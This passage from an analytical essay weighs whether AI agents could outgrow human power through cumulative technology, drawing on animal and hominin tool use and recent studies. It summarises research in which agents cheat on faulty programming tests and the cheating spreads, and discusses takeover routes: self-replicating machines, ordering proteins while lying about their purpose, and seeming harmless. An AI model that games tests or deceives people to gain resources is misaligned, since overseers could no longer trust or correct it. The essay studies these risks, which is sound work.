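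Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology set humans apart. He calls these "zero-to-one" differences, which can happen only once. After people have physics, for example, a cleverer mind can only improve the predictions. In online debates about how suddenly AI might take off, some people draw a similar conclusion from Henrich's account of culture. They accept that accumulating knowledge gave humans a sudden advantage over other animals, but think that an AI that did so only slightly faster than people would be more like a brilliant professor than a rival civilisation.

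The evidence supports these critics on where human power came from. Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Netsilik and still starved. The evidence gives less support to the idea of a single step from no accumulation to accumulation. Chimpanzees may have built up a few tool sets, and hominins had been accumulating improvements for more than half a million years before they dominated the world's large animals. If accumulation comes in degrees, a large increase in its speed could matter too.

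Yudkowsky's air conditioner example also counts against Vinding here. People in 1517 and 2017 had the same kind of brain, and both had language and cumulative technology. Vinding describes this kind of difference as merely quantitative, yet nobody would expect an army from 1517 to beat one from 2017.

Vinding also uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is wide. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the best human is about 2,500 points above a beginner, while the best possible player might be only about 700 points above the best human. But by his own figures, the weaker player would score only about 1.5 per cent at a gap of 700 points, so a gap that is small compared with the human range would still decide nearly every game.

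Chess is a poor model of most conflicts, however. A comment under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that most real interactions are repeated and can benefit both sides. In a game of chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, a driver can beat a cleverer opponent by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, which forces the opponent to swerve.

### Why AI might not need the human path

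Even if culture made humans powerful, AI might become powerful another way. Humans needed culture because nobody lives long enough or remembers enough to work everything out alone, and because every child is born without its parents' knowledge. A machine need not have any of these limits.

Chollet's point about high IQs is weak for a related reason. Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI reply that all humans have nearly the same brain, because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If a new mental ability needed ten parts, and half the population had each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Natural selection could then rarely act on the complete ability, so complicated new abilities can't be confined to a few geniuses. The achievements of an exceptional mathematician like John von Neumann are therefore weak evidence of what a much larger or faster mind could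 do.

His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. People built up knowledge of Go over many generations, and no human could have reinvented it alone and beaten the masters. AlphaGo Zero did both after three days of playing against itself, without studying human games. It is the closest known equivalent of an animal that finds hundreds of improvements in one lifetime.

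AlphaGo Zero still relied on accumulation. It kept what it learned from each game and built on it in the next, just as a culture builds on earlier knowledge. It could also play as many games as its hardware allowed, under exact rules and with a clear winner each time. Its success shows that one machine can make as much progress as many human generations when practice is easy and results are unambiguous, but engineering rarely offers those conditions.

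### Six limits on crows and handaxe makers

Whether the record applies to AI depends on whether AI systems share the limits that kept crows and handaxe makers from accumulating improvements in their technology. An *AI agent* here is a program that uses a language model, trained on very large amounts of text, to carry out tasks with little supervision.

| Condition | Limit on crows and early hominins | Does the limit apply to AI? |
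|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | What its group could show each youngster | No, except for know-how that nobody wrote down |
| Exact copying | Designs changed a little with each copy, and skills took years to learn | Not to the model; partly to what agents learn as they work |
| Number of workers | Few people to learn from | Mostly not, but copies of one model tend to have the same ideas |
| Working lifetime | A few decades, much of it spent learning | Not to the model; a single agent's run is usually short |
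| Loss | Skills died with the few who had them | Partly; agents overwrite useful notes and keep bad ones |
| Materials and experiments | Hands or bills, with materials close by | Yes, and more severely |

AI differs most from a young crow in its starting knowledge. A language model learns from much of what people have written, so it starts with thousands of years of accumulated know-how. Chollet is therefore partly right about AI. One commenter under the post about chimpanzees doubts that a modern language model would have been much use if trained in 1950, before there was an internet to learn from.

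Some know-how is missing from text. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) lists experts' unwritten rules of thumb among the open problems for AI in science. Osiurak's view that technical reasoning is largely non-verbal suggests there is a lot of such knowledge.

People can also learn from machines. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes a task in which only one of 600 people in all-human groups found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. Another 15 groups included machine players that used the strategy from the start. In nine of those groups, people in every generation learned it, even after the machines had gone. An AI would therefore soon lose part of its lead if its inventions were easy to see and copy, but would keep more of it if people couldn't understand them.

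### Exact copies, including of bad habits

Each copy in the handaxe-copying experiment had errors of about 3.4 per cent. A computer can copy a model's *weights*, the numbers that hold the abilities it gained in training, without errors. One commenter contrasts the 20 to 30 years it takes to train a human expert with the seconds or minutes an AI might need to copy itself.

AI agents usually don't change their weights as they work, so what they learn survives only in messages and files. Many agents keep *skills*, which are written procedures or pieces of code for later tasks. An exact copy of a skill helps another agent only if the skill is good enough for that agent to use.

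*GlossoGen* (2026) reports that AI agents invented new languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including agents that could not have built the languages alone. This resembles an experiment in which chimpanzees learned to use a vending machine that none had figured out unaided. *GlossoGen* concludes that current models have the foundations for cumulative culture, but cumulative culture also requires that what is learned improves over time.

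*A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) comes closer to showing improvement. Agents worked through six groups of 238 questions that require tools, revising a shared collection of skills after each group. The revised collections did better than the original on all six groups, so the gains extended beyond the questions that had prompted the changes. This arguably meets the weak definition of cumulative culture, although the researchers chose both the tasks and the measure of success.

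Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Cook and Lu (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, found that generations of learning agents outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime, provided the generations balanced learning from others with learning for themselves. That year, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had ten generations of agents play a sharing game. As *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) recounts, the better-scoring half survived each round and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents using one company's model, fell among those using another's, and did not rise reliably among those using a third. Those models are now old, but the results show that the same rules for passing on advice can lead to improvement or decline.

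Perfect copying also preserves mistakes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that came with a faulty test, which they could pass only by using a forbidden trick. An honest agent could report the test or submit correct code that failed it. In teams, agents could see their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it.

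Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected helped but did not prevent copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheat spread from neighbour to neighbour until 30 per cent of agents were cheating.

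In one of the experiments, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the agents picked up the method without copying anyone else's text. Young crows may learn to make pandanus tools in a similar way. The habit did not always last. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, against 32 per cent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

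These experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test each, but they show that agents can spread a behaviour quickly without improving anything if the check that selects it is faulty. A stone flake can be tested directly by cutting meat with it, whereas an agent's score may not reflect the quality of its work.

### Ten thousand workers

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* If all of them ran the whole time, they did about 100 years of continuous work. No population of handaxe makers could have put that much work into one problem so quickly.

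The agents had learned from centuries of mathematics, and they may also have used a recent human idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, having many agents helped finish work that someone else had begun.

Adding workers also helps less when they are alike. Under Henrich's formula, the best of 10,000 attempts is better than a typical one by 9.8 × *B*, where *B* measures how much attempts vary. If copies of one model varied only half as much as people do, the best attempt by 10,000 copies would be only as far above the typical one as the best attempt by about 75 people. Nobody has measured *B* for agents, so the halving is only an example.

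*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of AI research agents and an experiment in which six agents tried to improve the training of a model without seeing one another's work. Five of them found the same first improvement within their first two experiments, and the group spent about a third of its budget on duplicates. The agents that got further followed separate paths, and none could combine the results. The isolated agents' best error score was 0.9833, compared with 0.9777 for the full team (lower is better). They also ran fewer distinct experiments, 50 against 71, which may explain some of the difference.

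Chimpanzee communities that seldom exchange members may face a similar problem. AI agents can solve it by sharing files. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a public platform where agents post solutions, failed attempts and partial ideas for others to build on. But *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) compared two agents that shared their findings with two that did not, in three runs each, and found no significant difference in final scores. Two agents may have too little to share for it to make a difference.

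Large numbers of AI agents would therefore escape the limit that small groups placed on hominins only if the agents tried different things and shared what they found. Even so, Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI would not have to be smarter than people to defeat them, because systems of human ability could become numerous enough, and control enough resources, to rival human civilisation.

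### Short runs and lost skills

A handaxe maker's skill died with her unless somebody had learned it. A model's weights can last indefinitely, but an agent's work usually ends with its task, and the next agent has only the notes. This break was useful in Vaid's experiments, because a cheat that one agent had seen accepted made little difference to a fresh agent that had only the first agent's notes. The break could just as easily keep an agent from passing on a useful habit that it had not put into words.

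Storing more notes does not reliably help. According to *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026), agents that recorded skills without checking them improved at first, then lost most of their gains. Bad skills misled the agents directly and also influenced the skills they wrote later, which deleting the bad ones did not repair. The researchers got better results by adding a skill only if it passed several checks and improved performance when agents used it with the other skills.

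Agents can also lose good skills. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), the system had limited storage and dropped the least-used skills to make room. As the agents moved on to new kinds of mathematics problem, they lost skills for earlier kinds. Merging related skills before adding new ones reduced the loss. The experiments used small, inexpensive models, so more capable ones might have done better.

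Stronger models seem to manage their skills better. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.3-Codex kept a fairly small collection and reused it often, while the older GPT-4o accumulated more skills and used them less. *SkillFlow* (2026) found that results depended strongly on the model's ability and that wrong skills early on could do lasting harm. In the simulation by Vinicius and colleagues, people also ended up with better tools when they could remember only a few and forgot the worst.

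Under the threshold model, AI agents can still lose improvements faster than they gain them, but for different reasons than hominins did. Hominins could do little about a bad winter that killed the best toolmaker, whereas developers can keep backups, test each skill and restore an earlier version. Engineering can therefore reduce these losses, and there is little reason to expect them to hold AI back for hundreds of thousands of years.

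It is harder to know which changes are worth keeping. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' skills, cites a benchmark in which skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered their scores by 1.3 percentage points on average and helped in only one of five set-ups. The survey contrasts this with Voyager, an agent that plays a computer game and adds a skill to its library only after the skill has worked in the game. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the key to agents' progress is telling real improvements from noise. Cooks who prepare bitter manioc have the same problem, because they can't tell by taste whether a change to their method leaves a little poison behind.

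### Access to materials and experiments

A capuchin can crack a nut and see at once whether the stone works, but an AI system that designs an engine needs a person or machine to build and run it to test the design. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, from March 2026, rates AI's ability to operate laboratory equipment at levels 4 to 6 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness, which means the technology works in a laboratory or a realistic test but not yet in ordinary use.

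This helps explain why many of AI's greatest successes have been in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer. *EurekaBench* (2026) observes that AI agents are especially effective when the goal is explicit and the outcome verifiable, but that a correct solution doesn't necessarily bring a better understanding of the problem. The Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence that a large group of agents can produce new knowledge, but only weak evidence about how well they could design a machine, because nobody had to build anything to check the proof.

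Yudkowsky replies that needing some experience is different from needing a lot of it. He suggests that an AI might take three days to learn to control an unfamiliar body, and that this delay would hardly matter. The distinction is logically correct, and a much better engineer would presumably need fewer failed prototypes. But we can't infer from the archaeological record how many fewer, since hominins apparently tried things out and kept what worked. People who expect rapid change from AI tend to think that known physics and careful reasoning would be enough to design advanced machines, while those who don't expect it think that most of the work is in the testing. This disagreement is about engineering, and the record of animal and early hominin tool use can't settle it.

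### What follows from the record, and what doesn't

The evidence from crows, chimpanzees and handaxe makers firmly supports the conclusion that modest skill does not build on itself unless improvements are kept. The chimpanzees that Vale and colleagues tested lost most of their inventions. An agent that solves problems well but starts afresh each time may likewise do no better on its tenth attempt than on its first. Being somewhat better than people at engineering would therefore not by itself give an AI ever-growing power.

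The record doesn't rule out gaining power through far greater engineering skill, because no animal or hominin in it had such skill. Franklin's expedition has the same weakness as evidence. Its men were of ordinary ability, and an agent that was vastly more able, or could run thousands of experiments at once, might do better.

The record also doesn't show that keeping improvements is enough for dominance. Neanderthals kept many and still died out, and more than half a million years passed between clear signs of accumulation and the loss of large animals worldwide. AI agents that accumulate skills might gain power much sooner, because they could pass on improvements faster. The delay was about 27,500 generations of 20 years each. Agents that passed on improvements once a day would go through as many rounds in 75 years, and agents that did so every hour would need about three years. But hominins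 probably spent much of that time stuck below a series of ceilings, so agents might need more rounds or fewer.

### Dependence on human industry

The strongest remaining objection to the engineering-only route is that AI depends on the people it would have to overpower. If every human vanished today, AI systems would stop running once the power stations shut down. Humans never depended on chimpanzees in this way, and would have gone on hunting and making tools if every chimpanzee had vanished 50,000 years ago.

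According to CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, the growth of AI in the United States depends on advanced chips, money, electricity and skilled workers. The US government's AI plan of July 2025 had already added skilled labour to this list. Data centres need people to wire them, repair their cooling and make their chips, and AI cannot yet replace most of these workers. Chollet made the general point in 2017, when he called software just one cog in a bigger process.

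An AI that depends on people would need social skill as well as engineering to gain power. Among humans, the most powerful people are seldom the best engineers. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, observes that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power depended on millions of people obeying his orders. As long as AI needs people to build and repair things, its power over them would also depend on their cooperation, which they could withdraw.

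In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky argues that an AI's dependence might not last. An AI that could design proteins with any structure it chose could make its own living machinery, and he sees no reason why it wouldn't go on to build *von Neumann machines*, which make copies of themselves. Living cells already do this with common materials and without factories. In answer to the point about cogs, he jokes that a sceptical chimpanzee could have said no "superchimp" would ever build an economy that grew faster than the forest's supply of chimpanzee food. The first hominins depended on the local ecology as much as any ape, but their descendants learned to farm.

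The answer shows that the AI's dependence need not be permanent, but not how the AI would manage until its first self-copying machine worked. Somebody would have to make the first proteins and run the first tests, and the early versions would probably fail, as most prototypes do.

Defenders of the argument have some good replies, however. An AI would not need to be exceptionally persuasive to order proteins from a laboratory that sells them, because paying and lying about the purpose might be enough. The engineering-only route excludes superior social skill, but it allows the ordinary skill of a customer. People might also end the AI's dependence on them by building automated factories and putting AI in charge because it was cheaper.

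An AI could also depend on people without being in their power, just as people depend on cattle and wheat but control both. Unlike cattle, the electricians an AI relied on could notice what was happening and refuse to cooperate. But they would have to notice in time, agree about it and act together, and an AI that looked harmless would give them little reason to.

So the objection is strong as long as AI needs human workers, and its strength after that depends on facts that nobody has yet. Two observations would weaken it considerably: a group of factories that makes and repairs nearly all its own parts without people, and a run of complicated physical devices, designed by AI, that work on the first or second attempt. An AI that had both could build a growing technology with no help from anyone else, which no crow, chimpanzee or handaxe maker has done.
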